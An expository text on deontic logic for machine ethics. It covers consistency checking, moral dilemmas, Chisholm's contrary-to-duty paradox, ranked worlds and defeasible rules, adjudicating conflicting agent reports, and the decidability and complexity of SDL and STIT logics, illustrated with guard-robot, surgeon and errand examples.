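To prove a code consistent, it is enough to find a model with a world where all its formulas are true. By soundness, whatever follows from those formulas is also true at that world. No contradiction is true at any world, so none follows from the code. A failed search for a contradiction proves little, because the contradiction may need a longer derivation than anyone has tried.

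The guard robot's code has a model with one world, which is acceptable from its own standpoint and has no alarm and no intruder. Both rules are true there because their "if" parts are false. This proves that the code is consistent, but it doesn't show whether the rules conflict when there is an alarm or an intruder.

A bad code can also have a model. The harsh utilitarian code J from the intensive-care example is true in a model where R1's only obligatory choice is to end the life support.

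Model finders can do this work automatically. When Benzmüller and colleagues wrote the data-protection example in another logic, system E, the model finder Nitpick produced a model, which proved the premises consistent. They also asked theorem provers to derive a contradiction, but the provers ran out of time, which alone would have left the question open. Nitpick looks only for finite models, so its failure to find one does not prove inconsistency. Benzmüller and colleagues mention a student's work on a STIT logic with time, where the model finder was no help because the models have to be infinite.

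### The hammer and the package

Lyon and van Berkel give an example in which the duties are consistent and the facts are consistent, but the two together are inconsistent. Yara has borrowed a hammer from Kai and promised to return it before noon. She has also promised Lisa that she will pick up a package from the post office, which closes at noon. Let n mean "Yara gets the hammer to Kai before noon" and p mean "the package is picked up". Her duties are ⊗n and ⊗p, where ⊗ means "Yara ought to see to it that".

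Since Yara is the only agent, each of her choices can be modeled as a single world:

| World | Hammer returned | Package picked up |
|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes |
| w2 | yes | no |
| w3 | no | yes |
| w4 | no | no |

If w1 is her only obligatory choice, both duties are true, so the duties are consistent.

Now Yara realizes that she can't do both errands in time. In symbols, this is □([y]p → ¬[y]n), which means that whatever happens, if she sees to it that the package is picked up, she does not see to it that the hammer is returned. She can still do either errand, and she can leave either undone. All these facts are true in a model containing only w2, w3 and w4, so they are consistent too.

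No model makes the duties and the facts true together. Yara must have an obligatory choice. Since ⊗n and ⊗p are true, n and p hold at every world in that choice, so by making it she would see to both, which the facts rule out.

The same argument shows that the two duties on their own entail that Yara can do both errands, so her promises commit the theory to a claim about walking distances and opening hours. Similarly, the guard robot's rules entail in SDL that there is never a fire alarm while an intruder is on the ward, which nobody who wrote them meant to assert. Designers can use a prover to find which purely factual claims follow from a code, and then check whether those claims are true.

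Whether a prover detects Yara's problem depends on the logic. In SDL, On and Op are consistent with the fact that she does not do both, because the acceptable worlds can be ones where she does both. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that SDL allows conflicts that arise only from circumstances, even in a language that can express "she cannot do both". The contradiction appears once the logic includes the principle that ought implies can.

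That principle is not obviously right. McNamara considers someone who owes $10 tonight but has gambled away their last dime. The debtor seems both obligated to pay and unable to, and many people would see no contradiction in saying so. Still, adopting the principle has a practical benefit for a robot, because a consistency check can then detect incompatible errands before the robot sets out.

### Checks before and after deployment

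A check at design time covers only the facts the designers assumed. If n independent yes-or-no facts matter to a code, there are up to 2ⁿ situations to check. The guard robot has two such facts and four situations, one of which makes its theory inconsistent. With 30 facts there are more than a billion situations, and a computer checking a million per second would take about 18 minutes. With 60 facts, it would take more than 36,000 years.

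The alternative is a single proof that covers every situation. Suppose the designers amend the guard robot's second rule so that the robot ought to keep the door locked if there is an intruder and no fire alarm. If the alarm sounds, only the duty to unlock the door applies; otherwise, at most the duty to keep it locked applies. Either way, the robot fulfils any duty that applies in some possible world, and that world can serve as the acceptable one. This proof would still hold if the robot kept track of 58 further facts that neither rule mentions. But by amending the rule, the designers make a moral decision that escaping a fire matters more than stopping a thief, and they have to redo the proof whenever someone adds a rule about the door.

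Designers will also leave out facts that turn out to matter, such as the opening hours of a post office. A robot therefore needs to recheck its theory at run time, when new facts come in and before it derives verdicts from them. Lyon and van Berkel's proof search can do this for their logics. Speed may be an obstacle, and they concede that logical methods might not be the best choice for fast decisions. In the data-protection example, a prover found the contradiction within a few milliseconds, but it had only a handful of axioms to work with. Bringsjord and colleagues expected theories of up to four million formulas. Benzmüller and colleagues conclude from their experiments that machines can reason about broken rules at run time, though they call the experiments only a first step.

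A consistency check does not tell a robot whether a planned action is allowed. Lyon and van Berkel point out that it is consistent to say that Jade the cyclist ought to keep left and that she rides on the right. To vet an action, the robot has to determine whether the theory entails a duty not to perform it, and the answer is useful only if the theory is consistent.

If the check fails, the robot can no longer rely on any verdict, including one that it should call for help, so the failed check itself has to trigger the call to the overseers. The overseers will want to know which norms conflict, and Benzmüller and colleagues list finding a minimal set of conflicting norms among the tasks of a deontic reasoner. For the guard robot, the answer would be its two original rules, together with the facts that the alarm is sounding and an intruder is on the ward. The robot cannot change the facts,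 so one of the rules has to be revised or set aside.

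## Conflicting duties and duties already broken

If the guard robot's overseers respond to a conflict by revising one of its rules, they treat the conflict as a sign of a badly written rule. Some philosophers think that duties can conflict even in a good moral code, and that a code with no conflicts would misdescribe morality.

### The argument from dilemmas

In a *moral dilemma*, a person ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither duty overrides the other. The last condition excludes one of Plato's examples, in which a man has borrowed a weapon from a friend who is now out of his mind, because preventing harm is plainly more important than returning the weapon. In Jean-Paul Sartre's harder example, a student whose brother died in the German offensive of 1940 wants to join the fight, but he is his mother's only consolation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia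 of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Immanuel Kant, John Stuart Mill and W. D. Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory rules out dilemmas, and philosophers began to challenge this only in the last sixty years or so.

The best-known argument against dilemmas derives a contradiction from them. Suppose Yara has promised to return a hammer (n) and pick up a package (p) but has time for only one errand. Let O mean "Yara ought to see to it that" and C mean "Yara can see to it that".

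1. On (her promise to Kai)
2. Op (her promise to Lisa)
3. ¬C(n ∧ p) (she cannot do both)
4. (On ∧ Op) → O(n ∧ p) (two duties make a joint duty)
5. O(n ∧ p) → C(n ∧ p) ("ought" implies "can")
6. O(n ∧ p) (from lines 1, 2 and 4)
7. C(n ∧ p) (from lines 5 and 6)

Lines 3 and 7 contradict each other. Anyone who thinks both of Yara's duties are real has to reject line 4 or line 5. E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected the principle that ought implies can. Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected the principle in line 4, known as *agglomeration*.

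Opponents of dilemmas can keep both principles by denying that Yara has both duties. Some say she has a single duty to do one errand or the other, O(n ∨ p). This seems right for a rescuer who can reach only one of two drowning people, since few would say she does wrong whichever one she saves. A robot's designers would have to write in such either-or duties deliberately, because the rule "resuscitate every patient who needs it" produces a separate duty for each patient, even when the robot can reach only one.

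Rejecting line 4 or line 5 is not enough to defend dilemmas, because another argument in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses neither principle. Since Yara cannot do both errands, picking up the package means not returning the hammer. If whatever a dutiful act unavoidably brings about is also a duty, she ought not to return the hammer (O¬n). But she ought to return it, so SDL's axiom D implies that it is not the case that she ought not to return it, which contradicts O¬n.

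Most defenders of dilemmas regard D as basic, so they commonly reply by denying the principle that if an act is a duty, so is whatever it brings about. Without this principle, a robot would lose some useful inferences. For example, if a robot nurse has to open a cabinet to give a dose, the principle lets it infer a duty to open the cabinet from its duty to give the dose.

### Williams and Marcus

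In his 1965 paper *Ethical consistency*, Williams compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and desire. Someone who discovers that two of their beliefs conflict has reason to think one of them is false. Williams held that a conflict of duties need not cast doubt on either duty, and that the duty a person fails to act on leaves a remainder, which the person may feel as regret.

In *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, Beirlaen (2011) reports Williams's argument against agglomeration. Williams argues that nobody aware of such a conflict thinks they ought to do both things. They think they ought to do each, just as they can do each but not both.

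Agglomeration is a theorem of SDL, so rejecting it means giving up SDL. The formula n → (p → (n ∧ p)) is a tautology, so necessitation makes it obligatory, and applying axiom K twice gives On → (Op → O(n ∧ p)).

Beirlaen objects that ordinary reasoning needs agglomeration, and gives an example from Horty. The law requires Smith to fight in the army or perform alternative service, but he is a pacifist, so he ought not to fight. Obviously he ought to perform alternative service, but deriving that requires combining his two duties. Beirlaen therefore proposes combining duties only if the person can fulfil them together. This restriction still allows the conclusion about Smith, and it avoids the contradiction in Yara's case because she can't fulfil both of her duties.

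This repair is still not safe for a robot. Yara's duty to return the hammer entails a duty to return the hammer or kill Mary, by the same reasoning as in Ross's paradox. She could pick up the package and kill Mary, so the restricted rule allows the combined duty "pick up the package, and return the hammer or kill Mary". Since she cannot do both errands, she can fulfil that duty only by killing Mary. A designer who adopts Beirlaen's rule would also have to block the step that adds "or kill Mary".

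Ruth Barcan Marcus (1980) defended the possibility of moral dilemmas using a definition of consistency for rules. She called rules consistent if there is some possible world where people can obey all of them in all the circumstances that arise there (quoted in McConnell 1988, *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts*). The guard robot's original rules are consistent by this definition, because there are possible worlds where an intrusion and a fire alarm never happen at the same time.

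SDL is stricter about the duties that hold in a given situation, since it requires some acceptable world to fulfil all of them at once. On a night with both a fire alarm and an intruder, no world fulfils both of the guard robot's duties, so its theory is inconsistent in SDL. The rules are still consistent by Marcus's definition, because the robot can obey them all in other worlds where the facts are different.

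Under her definition, a code with dilemmas can be consistent, but the definition does not identify a false premise in the argument about Yara. The contradiction in that argument follows from statements about what Yara ought to do, whereas the definition concerns rules. McConnell accepts that theories with dilemmas can be consistent in Marcus's sense but notes that they may still conflict with basic principles of deontic logic.

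He also doubts that this kind of consistency helps anyone who has to act. A defense attorney must keep a client's disclosures confidential and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. The attorney could obey both rules in a world where clients never lie under oath, but knowing this doesn't help when a client has just lied. McConnell finds dilemmas troubling because a theory that allows them can recommend incompatible actions.

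Marcus accepted that some conflicts have no solution. In an example that Greenspan (1983) discusses, a doctor can save only one of two patients who need attention equally. For Marcus, the doctor ought to save each of them, and more information would not settle which to choose. She added that people should arrange their lives and institutions so that fewer such conflicts arise. A hospital could do this by putting another doctor on the shift.

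### What remains of an unmet duty

Williams and Marcus appealed to what people feel after a conflict. Guilt seems appropriate whichever choice Sartre's student makes, and it seems appropriate only if he has done something wrong. Opponents reply that regret would be enough. An army medic who has to amputate a leg without enough anesthetic will regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Insisting that the student should feel guilt assumes that he faces a real dilemma, which is what the argument was supposed to prove. Fives (2024) also argues that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason.

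For robots, I find the question of feelings less important than what they should do next. Ross thought that someone who breaks a trivial promise in order to help a person in need should make it up to the person they promised.

Likewise, if Yara picks up the package, she should at least call Kai about the hammer. Duties like this apply only because someone has not met another duty. If that person was wrong not to meet it, logicians call the new duty a *contrary-to-duty obligation*. One example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy is the duty to pay a fine for returning library books late.

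### The surgeon who does not operate

Contrary-to-duty obligations cause problems in SDL even without a dilemma. Roderick Chisholm showed this in 1963 with a paradox, which Bringsjord and colleagues retell using a surgeon called Jones. Let s mean "Jones performs lifesaving surgery" and t mean "Jones tells the patient that he is going to operate".

1. Os (Jones ought to operate)
2. O(s → t) (it ought to be that if he operates, he tells the patient)
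3. ¬s → O¬t (if he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient that he will)
4. ¬s (he does not operate)

All four statements can plainly be true together, and Bringsjord and colleagues would bet that this has happened in some hospital. Yet SDL derives a contradiction:

5. O(s → t) → (Os → Ot) (K)
6. Os → Ot (modus ponens, from lines 2 and 5)
7. Ot (modus ponens, from lines 1 and 6)
8. O¬t (modus ponens, from lines 3 and 4)
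9. Ot → ¬O¬t (D)
10. ¬O¬t (modus ponens, from lines 7 and 9)

Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other. The data-protection rules that produced a duty to kill the boss have the same form.

Lines 2 and 3 are both conditional duties, but O stands in front of the whole conditional in line 2 and inside it in line 3. Writing both the same way removes the contradiction but makes one of them redundant. If line 3 becomes O(¬s → ¬t), it follows from line 1. So does O(¬s → t), which reverses the advice about telling the patient. If line 2 instead becomes s → Ot, it follows from line 4, because a conditional with a false "if" part is true. In English, none of the four statements follows from the others, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this independence among the conditions a good formalization should meet.

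Bringsjord and colleagues admit that their method works only in "pristine environments" where nobody has done wrong. But even if robots never fail, the people who work with them will. A robot that delivers Jones's messages to patients, for example, has to determine whether to announce the operation, and from an inconsistent theory it can prove that any action is obligatory.

### Ranking the worlds

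One repair introduces a new operator for conditional duties. O(q | p), "given p, it ought to be that q", is true if q holds in all the best worlds where p holds. The worlds therefore need a ranking, instead of a simple division into acceptable and unacceptable ones. For Jones, it could look like this:

| World | Jones operates | Jones tells the patient he will | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | yes | yes | 1 (best) |
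| w2 | yes | no | 2 |
| w3 | no | no | 3 |
| w4 | no | yes | 4 (worst) |

Jones operates in the best world, so he ought to operate. Among the worlds where he operates, w1 is best, so given that he operates, he ought to tell the patient. Among the worlds where he does not operate, w3 is best, so given that he does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient. If w3 is the actual world, all four of Chisholm's statements are true there without contradiction. Benzmüller and colleagues found the data-protection rules consistent in System E, which is a logic of this kind.

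However, "Jones ought not to tell the patient" no longer follows from "given that Jones does not operate, he ought not to tell the patient" and "Jones does not operate". His unconditional duty is to tell the patient, because he does so in w1, the best world. A robot that considered only this unconditional duty would conclude that Jones should announce an operation that isn't going to happen.

If the robot included every known fact in the condition, broken duties would disappear. Given that Jones does not operate, the best remaining world is one where he does not operate, so O(¬s | ¬s) is true and the robot would conclude that he ought not to operate. The same reasoning would make every known fact obligatory.

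*Dyadic Deontic Detachment* shows how to recover some of the lost inferences. In its logic, duties hold at particular times, and a rule derives an actual duty from a conditional one in certain circumstances. Suppose the rule applies once nobody can change whether the condition holds. Then, while the operating room is available, Jones ought to operate and tell the patient that he will. Once the chance to operate has passed, he ought not to tell the patient that he will.

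Designers would then have to track what each agent can still change. Jones may be able to change his mind until noon, but the robot that carries his messages cannot change it for him. The robot's duty to stay silent may therefore begin while Jones still ought to operate.

### Ranking the rules

Another repair ranks the rules and sets aside the lowest-ranked one that contributes to a contradiction. Jones's case has three rules, so there are six possible rankings, and the result depends on which rule comes last:

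- **The duty to operate comes last.** The other two rules and the fact that Jones does not operate then imply that he ought *not* to operate.
- **The rule about staying silent comes last.** Jones ought to tell the patient about an operation that he is not going to perform.
- **The rule about telling the patient comes last.** Jones ought to operate, and he ought not to tell the patient that he will.

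Only the last result looks right, and even that is odd in SDL because agglomeration combines the two duties into a duty to operate without telling the patient, which nobody wanted to impose on Jones. Ranked worlds avoid this because the duty of silence remains conditional on his not operating.

A fixed ranking is also hard to defend morally. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preventing harm matters more than returning a weapon to someone dangerous, but an important promise can matter more than preventing a slight harm, so no single order of the two rules gets both cases right. Ranking rules also doesn't help when a single rule produces both duties, as with the doctor's two patients.

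### Rules with exceptions

A *defeasible* rule supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. Chisholm's paradox derives a duty to tell the patient from the duty to operate, and a duty not to tell the patient from the fact that Jones does not operate. *Deontic Logic with Defeasible Detachment* permits both inferences, but only defeasibly. Its system runs in d-Prolog, a programming language.

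In the surgery case, a robot that knows only that Jones ought to operate could conclude that he ought to tell the patient. If it then learned that he will not operate, it would conclude instead that he ought not to tell the patient. This requires deciding that the inference from the fact defeats the inference from the duty. If neither defeated the other, the robot would reach no conclusion about whether Jones ought to tell the patient.

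Designers also have to distinguish exceptions from violations. A fire alarm cancels the guard robot's duty to keep the door locked, so the robot breaks no duty by unlocking it. But Jones's duty to operate remains even if he does not operate, and a program that treated his failure as an exception would wrongly infer that he had broken no duty.

The larger drawback of defeasible rules is that a new fact can overturn a verdict, whereas in standard deontic logic (SDL) adding premises never invalidates a derivation. Whoever audits the robot therefore has to check both that its argument is correct and that it has not missed an exception. A robot's proof that its actions are permissible is then a weaker reason to trust it.

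### When the reports contradict each other

A robot with a consistent ethical code can still end up with an inconsistent theory if its sources disagree about the facts. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) call inconsistency "a virtual guarantee" when many artificial agents report what they observe. They propose an adjudicator, an agent that weighs the reports and recommends an action.

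The adjudicator records each report in its theory as a belief of its source, not as a fact. "The drone believes that the building is empty" and "the radar operator believes that it is occupied" can both be true, so recording them causes no contradiction.

In their example, a NATO squad suspects that terrorists in a former hospital are preparing an attack, but there may be civilians inside. The adjudicator applies the doctrine of double effect, which sets conditions for permissible actions that have both good and bad effects. Only one condition is in doubt, namely whether destroying the building would do enough good on balance. The adjudicator's belief that it would not can have one of four strengths:

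- **Level 1**: at least one other agent believes it.
- **Level 2**: believing it is also more reasonable than withholding judgment.
- **Level 3**: believing it is also more reasonable than believing the opposite.
- **Level 4**: every agent believes it.

Other things being equal, a belief is more reasonable if more agents hold it. The reports arrive in this order:

| Report | Would destroying the building do enough good? | Strength of the adjudicator's belief that it would not |
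|---|---|---|
| High-altitude drone: nobody is inside | no | 3 |
| Low-altitude drone, with a bug: someone is both inside and not inside | judgment withheld | 2 |
| Wall-penetrating radar: two people are assembling a weapon | yes | 1 |
| Low-altitude drone, after a fix: the people are civilians with a car engine | no | 3 |

The adjudicator concludes that the squad may not destroy the building. Under the definitions, the strength in the second row should have risen from level 2 to level 3, because nobody yet believed the opposite. The final verdict does not depend on this. Only part of the reasoning ran on a theorem prover.

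Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola want the adjudicator to judge the strength of each agent's argument, so that it can disregard a report if another agent has a better one. John Pollock's earlier program, OSCAR, similarly gave each premise a strength from 0 to 1 and let arguments from stronger premises defeat those from weaker ones. In the hospital example, however, the adjudicator mostly counts how many agents are on each side.

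Two agents oppose the strike and one supports it, but of the two opponents, the high-altitude drone found nobody in the building and the repaired drone found civilians. The radar also detected people, so the high-altitude drone was probably wrong. Without its report, one agent remains on each side, and the definitions support both conclusions equally. The building would then be safe only if the code also required proof that destroying it is permissible.

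## Decidable logics and how they are decided

Suppose a robot may act only if its prover finds a proof that the action is permissible. If the prover has searched for an hour without success, there may be no proof, or it may need only another minute to find one. A logic is decidable if some program can always determine whether a formula has a proof, and not all logics are decidable.

A question about formulas, such as "is this formula valid?", is *decidable* if some procedure halts on every formula with the right yes or no. It is *semi-decidable* if some procedure halts with a yes whenever the answer is yes, but may run forever when the answer is no. Neither definition limits how long a procedure may take before it halts. Logicians call a logic decidable if validity in it is decidable. A program can then also decide whether a verdict such as Or ("Dana ought to return the car") follows from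 a finite theory, by joining the theory's formulas with ∧ and testing whether "if all of these, then Or" is valid.

A logic is at least semi-decidable if it is sound and complete and a program can check its proofs. The program lists every possible proof, shortest first, and stops if it finds one that ends in the formula being tested. If the formula is valid, it has a proof, which the program eventually reaches, but if it is invalid, the program never stops. First-order logic, which can express rules about all patients or all actions, is semi-decidable but not decidable. Propositional logic, SDL and the STIT logics are decidable.

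### Truth tables

In propositional logic, a truth table decides whether any formula is valid. The table has one row for each way of making the atoms (the simplest sentences) true or false, and a formula is valid if it is true in every row. Checking that r follows from b and b → r takes four rows. Both premises are true in only one row, and r is also true in that row.

Each additional atom doubles the number of rows in the truth table, just as it doubles the number of situations in a consistency check, so 30 atoms give more than a billion rows. A robot that checks a million rows per second and has one second to decide can handle about 20 atoms, and a computer a thousand times faster could handle only about 30. Practical solvers do much better on most formulas because they skip a whole block of rows as soon as they find a premise that is false in all of them, but such shortcuts don't help with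 some formulas.

### Finite models

A truth table cannot decide formulas of SDL, because whether the formula Or is true depends on the acceptable worlds. There are infinitely many models to consider, some with infinitely many worlds. SDL is still decidable because it has the *finite model property*: every satisfiable formula (one that is true at some world of some model) is true at some world of a finite model.

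The finite model property allows a program to decide whether a formula is valid by alternating between the steps of two searches. One search lists proofs until it finds a proof of the formula, and the other lists finite models until it finds one in which the formula is false. If the formula is valid, the completeness of the logic guarantees that the first search succeeds. If it is not valid, its negation is satisfiable, and the finite model property guarantees that the second search succeeds. *Completeness of logics with the transitive closure modality and related logics* (2020) gives this result as Harrop's theorem, which states that a logic with finitely many axioms and the finite model property is decidable.

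Proving that a logic has the finite model property can be hard, even when its axioms look simple. *Knocking Down Boxes* (Knudstorp, 2025) settled the long-open question of whether a family of logics with axioms such as □□□p → □□p has the property. If □ is read as "it ought to be that", this axiom reduces three nested obligations to two.

For SDL the argument is short, and it also limits the size of the model. Suppose a formula is true at some world of a model, which may be infinite. Let n be the number of its subformulas, the formulas it is built from, including itself. Sort the worlds into groups, putting two worlds together if they agree on every subformula. Since each subformula is either true or false, there are at most 2ⁿ groups. Now build a new model with one world for each group:

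- An atom of the formula is true at a group if it is true at the group's members.
- Group B is acceptable from group A if some world in A had an acceptable world in B.

Every old world had an acceptable world, so every group has an acceptable group, as seriality requires. The subformulas also keep their truth values. The only difficult case is a subformula of the form Oψ. Suppose Oψ is true throughout A. If B is acceptable from A, then some world in A had an acceptable world in B. Since ψ was true at that acceptable world, it is true throughout B. If Oψ is instead false throughout A, then some world in A had an acceptable world where ψ was false, and the group containing that acceptable world is acceptable from A. The original formula is therefore true in a model with at most 2ⁿ worlds.

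Logicians call this construction *filtration*. The Open Logic Project's free textbook defines it relative to a set of formulas that contains every subformula of its members.

With this limit, a program can check every model with up to 2ⁿ worlds and then stop, so it no longer needs to search for proofs. This is impractical even for short formulas. A model with two worlds is enough to satisfy Or ∧ ¬r, "Dana ought to return the car and does not", but the formula has four subformulas, so the limit is 16 worlds. Sixteen worlds form 256 ordered pairs, and the second world in each pair is either acceptable from the first or not, which gives 2²⁵⁶ (about 10⁷⁷) arrangements.

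### The cost of deciding SDL

A better method works through one world at a time. Suppose the formula is a list of plain facts, duties and permissions joined by "and". The program first checks that no two facts contradict each other. Then, for each permission, it checks that what is permitted could happen in a world where all the duties are fulfilled. If there are no permissions, it checks that all the duties could be fulfilled together. Each of these checks on duties and permissions is the same problem with one layer of O and P removed, and the program can clear the memory used for one before starting the next. If the formula contains "or", the program tries the alternatives one after another.

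This method needs little memory, though it may take a very long time. Hemaspaandra's *The Complexity of Poor Man's Logic* classifies satisfiability in SDL as PSPACE-complete. A problem is in PSPACE if the memory it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A PSPACE-complete problem is one of the hardest in PSPACE, because every other problem in PSPACE translates into it efficiently.

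Much of the difficulty comes from nesting. Hemaspaandra gives a fairly short formula that is true only in models with at least 2ⁿ worlds, but its operators are nested n deep. Moral codes seldom nest duties even three deep. Without nesting, a satisfiable formula needs only the actual world plus one acceptable world for each permission, or plus a single acceptable world if there are no permissions.

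"Or" also makes SDL harder to decide. Hemaspaandra proves that satisfiability in SDL takes only polynomial time to decide for formulas that don't contain "or" and use "not" only in front of atoms. A list of such formulas is satisfiable exactly when every pair is satisfiable, so checking 300 duties means checking 44,850 pairs. This pairwise test depends on axiom D, which rules out conflicts of duty. Without D, "p is obligatory", "not-p is obligatory" and "q is permissible" are compatible in pairs but not all together, whereas D makes the first two contradict each other.

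Few codes have this simple form, since a rule such as "if the alarm sounds, unlock the door" is equivalent to an "or" statement, "either the alarm does not sound, or the robot ought to unlock the door". Once the robot has detected whether the alarm is sounding, it can replace the rule with a plain duty to unlock the door if it is, or drop the rule if it isn't. If all its rules can be simplified this way, the fast method applies to what remains. The method does not apply if the robot also has to take into account that it can do any two of three errands but not all three, because "not all three" is another "or".

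### Horty's logic with two values

Murakami found a complete set of axioms for Horty's deontic STIT logic and showed that the logic is decidable, even though its models assign every world a real number. The proof shows that every consistent formula has a finite model in which the only values are 0 and 1.

Horty's gamble shows why so few values can be enough. Both choices are optimal with the dollar amounts ($10, $5 and $0), and they stay optimal if all three outcomes get the value 1. If the gambler could also burn the money, that outcome would get the value 0, and both other choices would still dominate burning it. The construction is harder with several agents because they all share one assignment of values. Murakami notes that the construction relies on the independence of agents.

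The real numbers were meant to represent second-best and third-best outcomes, but Murakami's result means that they make no difference to which duties follow from which. The logic alone therefore cannot express that one breach of duty is worse than another, so in the intensive-care example Bringsjord and colleagues had to add their ranking of the four outcomes as separate formulas.

### Working backwards from the formula

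Lyon and van Berkel decide deontic STIT logics by searching for a proof, and they were the first to do so for this class of logics. Their algorithm starts from the formula in question and tries to describe a situation in which it is false. It begins with one world and applies rules such as these:

- If "A or B" is false at a world, both A and B are false there.
- If "A and B" is false at a world, the search splits into two branches, one where A is false and one where B is false.
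- If ◇A is false, A is false at every world, including any that the search adds later.
- If □A is false, the search adds a world where A is false.
- If [i]A is false at a world, the search adds a world to the same choice of agent i, and A is false there.
- If ⊗ᵢA is false, the search adds a world to agent i's obligatory choices, and A is false there.

Further rules make the description fit the definition of a STIT model. For example, they give every agent an obligatory choice and add a world wherever the independence of agents requires several agents' choices to overlap.

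A branch fails when some atom would have to be both true and false at the same world. If every branch fails, the formula cannot be false, and the record of the search, read in reverse, is a proof. If a branch has not failed and the rules can add nothing more to it, its worlds form a countermodel. The algorithm therefore returns a proof or a countermodel with its answer, and an overseer can check either one.

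### A search that never ends

Rules that add worlds can keep adding them. Lyon and van Berkel show this with the formula ◇[1]p ∨ ◇[2]q, in a setting where each agent has at most two choices. The formula means that agent 1 can see to it that p or agent 2 can see to it that q.

For the formula to be false, [1]p and [2]q must both be false at every world. Part of the search goes like this:

1. At the first world, [1]p is false, so the search adds a second world to the same choice of agent 1, with p false.
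2. At the second world, [2]q is false, so the search adds a third world to the same choice of agent 2, with q false.
3. At the third world, [1]p is false, so the search adds a fourth world to the same choice of agent 1, with p false.
4. At the fourth world, [2]q is false, so the search adds a fifth, and so on forever.

Yet the formula has a simple countermodel, a single world where p and q are both false. The search misses this countermodel because it adds a new world whenever no world in that choice is already marked as making p (or q) false. According to Lyon and van Berkel, an earlier algorithm by Negri and Pavlović for STIT logic without obligations can run into the same problem.

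Their remedy is *loop-checking*. The algorithm compares each new world with its ancestors, except the starting world. In the example, p, [1]p and [2]q are all false at the fourth world, as they are at the second. The algorithm therefore adds nothing further from the fourth world and uses the second in its place in the countermodel. Two worlds match only if they also belong to the obligatory choices of the same agents.

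With this check, the search always ends. Every formula it writes down at a world is part of the original formula, so a world can have only finitely many different lists of formulas. Any chain of new worlds must eventually repeat one.

Outside deontic logic, *A decision procedure for intuitionistic modal logic IS4 (and IK4)* (Girlando, Kuznets and colleagues, 2026) combines a similar proof system with loop-checking to decide a logic of necessity that does not assume "p or not p". This procedure, too, returns either a proof or a finite countermodel.

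### Must Yara walk?

Lyon and van Berkel demonstrate the algorithm with Yara, who has promised to return Kai's hammer before noon. Let n mean "Yara gets to Kai's place before noon" and f mean "Yara goes on foot". The theory contains four formulas:

- ⊗n: she ought to see to it that she arrives before noon.
- ◇[y]¬n: she can see to it that she does not.
- ◇[y]f: she can go on foot.
- □(f → n): if she goes on foot, she arrives before noon.

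The question is whether ⊗f follows, in other words whether she has a duty to walk. The algorithm returns a countermodel with four worlds, each of which is a separate choice for Yara:

| World | On foot | Before noon | In Yara's obligatory choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | no | yes | no |
| w2 | no | no | no |
| w3 | yes | yes | no |
| w4 | no | yes | yes |

All four premises are true here. She arrives before noon in w4, her only obligatory choice; she can be late (w2); she can walk (w3); and in the only world where she walks, she is on time. But in w4 she does not walk (perhaps she takes the bus), so she has no duty to walk. The search started with w1 and added w2 because she can be late, w3 because she can walk, and w4 to make ⊗f false.

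Now suppose that walking is the only way to arrive on time. The last premise becomes □(n → f), and the answer changes. The search runs as follows:

1. Suppose that ⊗f is false. Then there is a world x in Yara's obligatory choices where she does not walk.
2. She arrives before noon in x. (from ⊗n)
3. If she arrives before noon in x, she walks in x. (from □(n → f))
4. Line 3 gives two branches. In one, she does not arrive before noon in x, which contradicts line 2. In the other, she walks in x, which contradicts line 1.

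Both branches fail, so ⊗f follows and Yara ought to walk. The proof in the paper is longer because it also applies □(n → f) to the starting world, which splits the search into two halves that each repeat the same argument. Lyon and van Berkel acknowledge that the algorithm does not always find the shortest proof, and they suggest removing unneeded premises from a proof before showing it to anyone.

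The duty to walk depends on a fact about transport, so a robot using an outdated bus timetable to advise Yara could prove that she ought to walk even though she could take the bus. In the original case, where walking is just one way to be on time, the robot could also check whether Yara ought *not* to walk. The answer would again be no, since nothing in the premises counts against walking.

Lyon and van Berkel intend such proofs and countermodels as explanations for experts, not laypeople. Diagrams may make countermodels easier to understand. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) describes a tool for students that draws countermodels from the model finder Nitpick, which are almost unreadable as text. Each world appears as a labelled point, with arrows to the worlds acceptable from it.

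### A decidable logic and a program that decides it

A logic is decidable if some procedure can always determine, in finite time, whether a formula is valid. That procedure may not have been built into a prover, so a robot's prover may run forever even on a decidable logic. According to Lyon and van Berkel, Murakami proved Horty's logic decidable in 2004, but the implementation behind Bringsjord and colleagues' proposal, which came a year later, had no search that was guaranteed to stop. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007), in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories*, report the same problem in two other proof systems for STIT logic, which could prove every valid formula but did not guarantee that a search would end.

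The gap can also appear within a single piece of software. *Growing a Modular Framework for Modal Systems* (2025) presents HOLMS, a library that searches for proofs and countermodels in several logics of necessity. Its search always terminates for K, T and GL. K4, in which whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary, is also decidable, but HOLMS provides only a semi-decision procedure for it, so a user cannot tell whether a long-running query in K4 will ever finish.

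Lyon and van Berkel prove that their algorithm terminates, but they leave writing and testing provers based on it to future work. Its speed on a hospital's rules is therefore still unknown.

### Deciding before a deadline

Balbiani and colleagues showed that satisfiability in STIT logic without obligations is NP-complete for a single agent and NEXPTIME-complete for two or more. With a single agent, every satisfiable formula has a model whose number of worlds grows at most with the square of the formula's length, and checking that model is quick. With two or more agents, their limit for a formula of length n is 2ⁿ worlds, and even checking a correctly guessed model may take exponential time. For a formula of length 40, this limit is more than a trillion worlds, compared with roughly 1,600 for a single agent.

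Better algorithms will not remove this difference, because provably no algorithm solves a NEXPTIME-complete problem in polynomial time on every input. Deontic STIT logic for several agents is at least as hard to decide as the logic without obligations, because it contains every formula of that logic. Yara's errand involves one agent, but the intensive-care example has two robots, and a robot that reasons about the choices of the people around it also needs a logic with at least two agents.

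Balbiani and colleagues point out that STIT logic with two agents is the same as a logic of two-dimensional grids, in which one agent chooses a row and the other a column. The corresponding logic of three-dimensional grids is undecidable, but STIT logic with three agents is decidable, only because its conditions differ from those of the three-dimensional grid.

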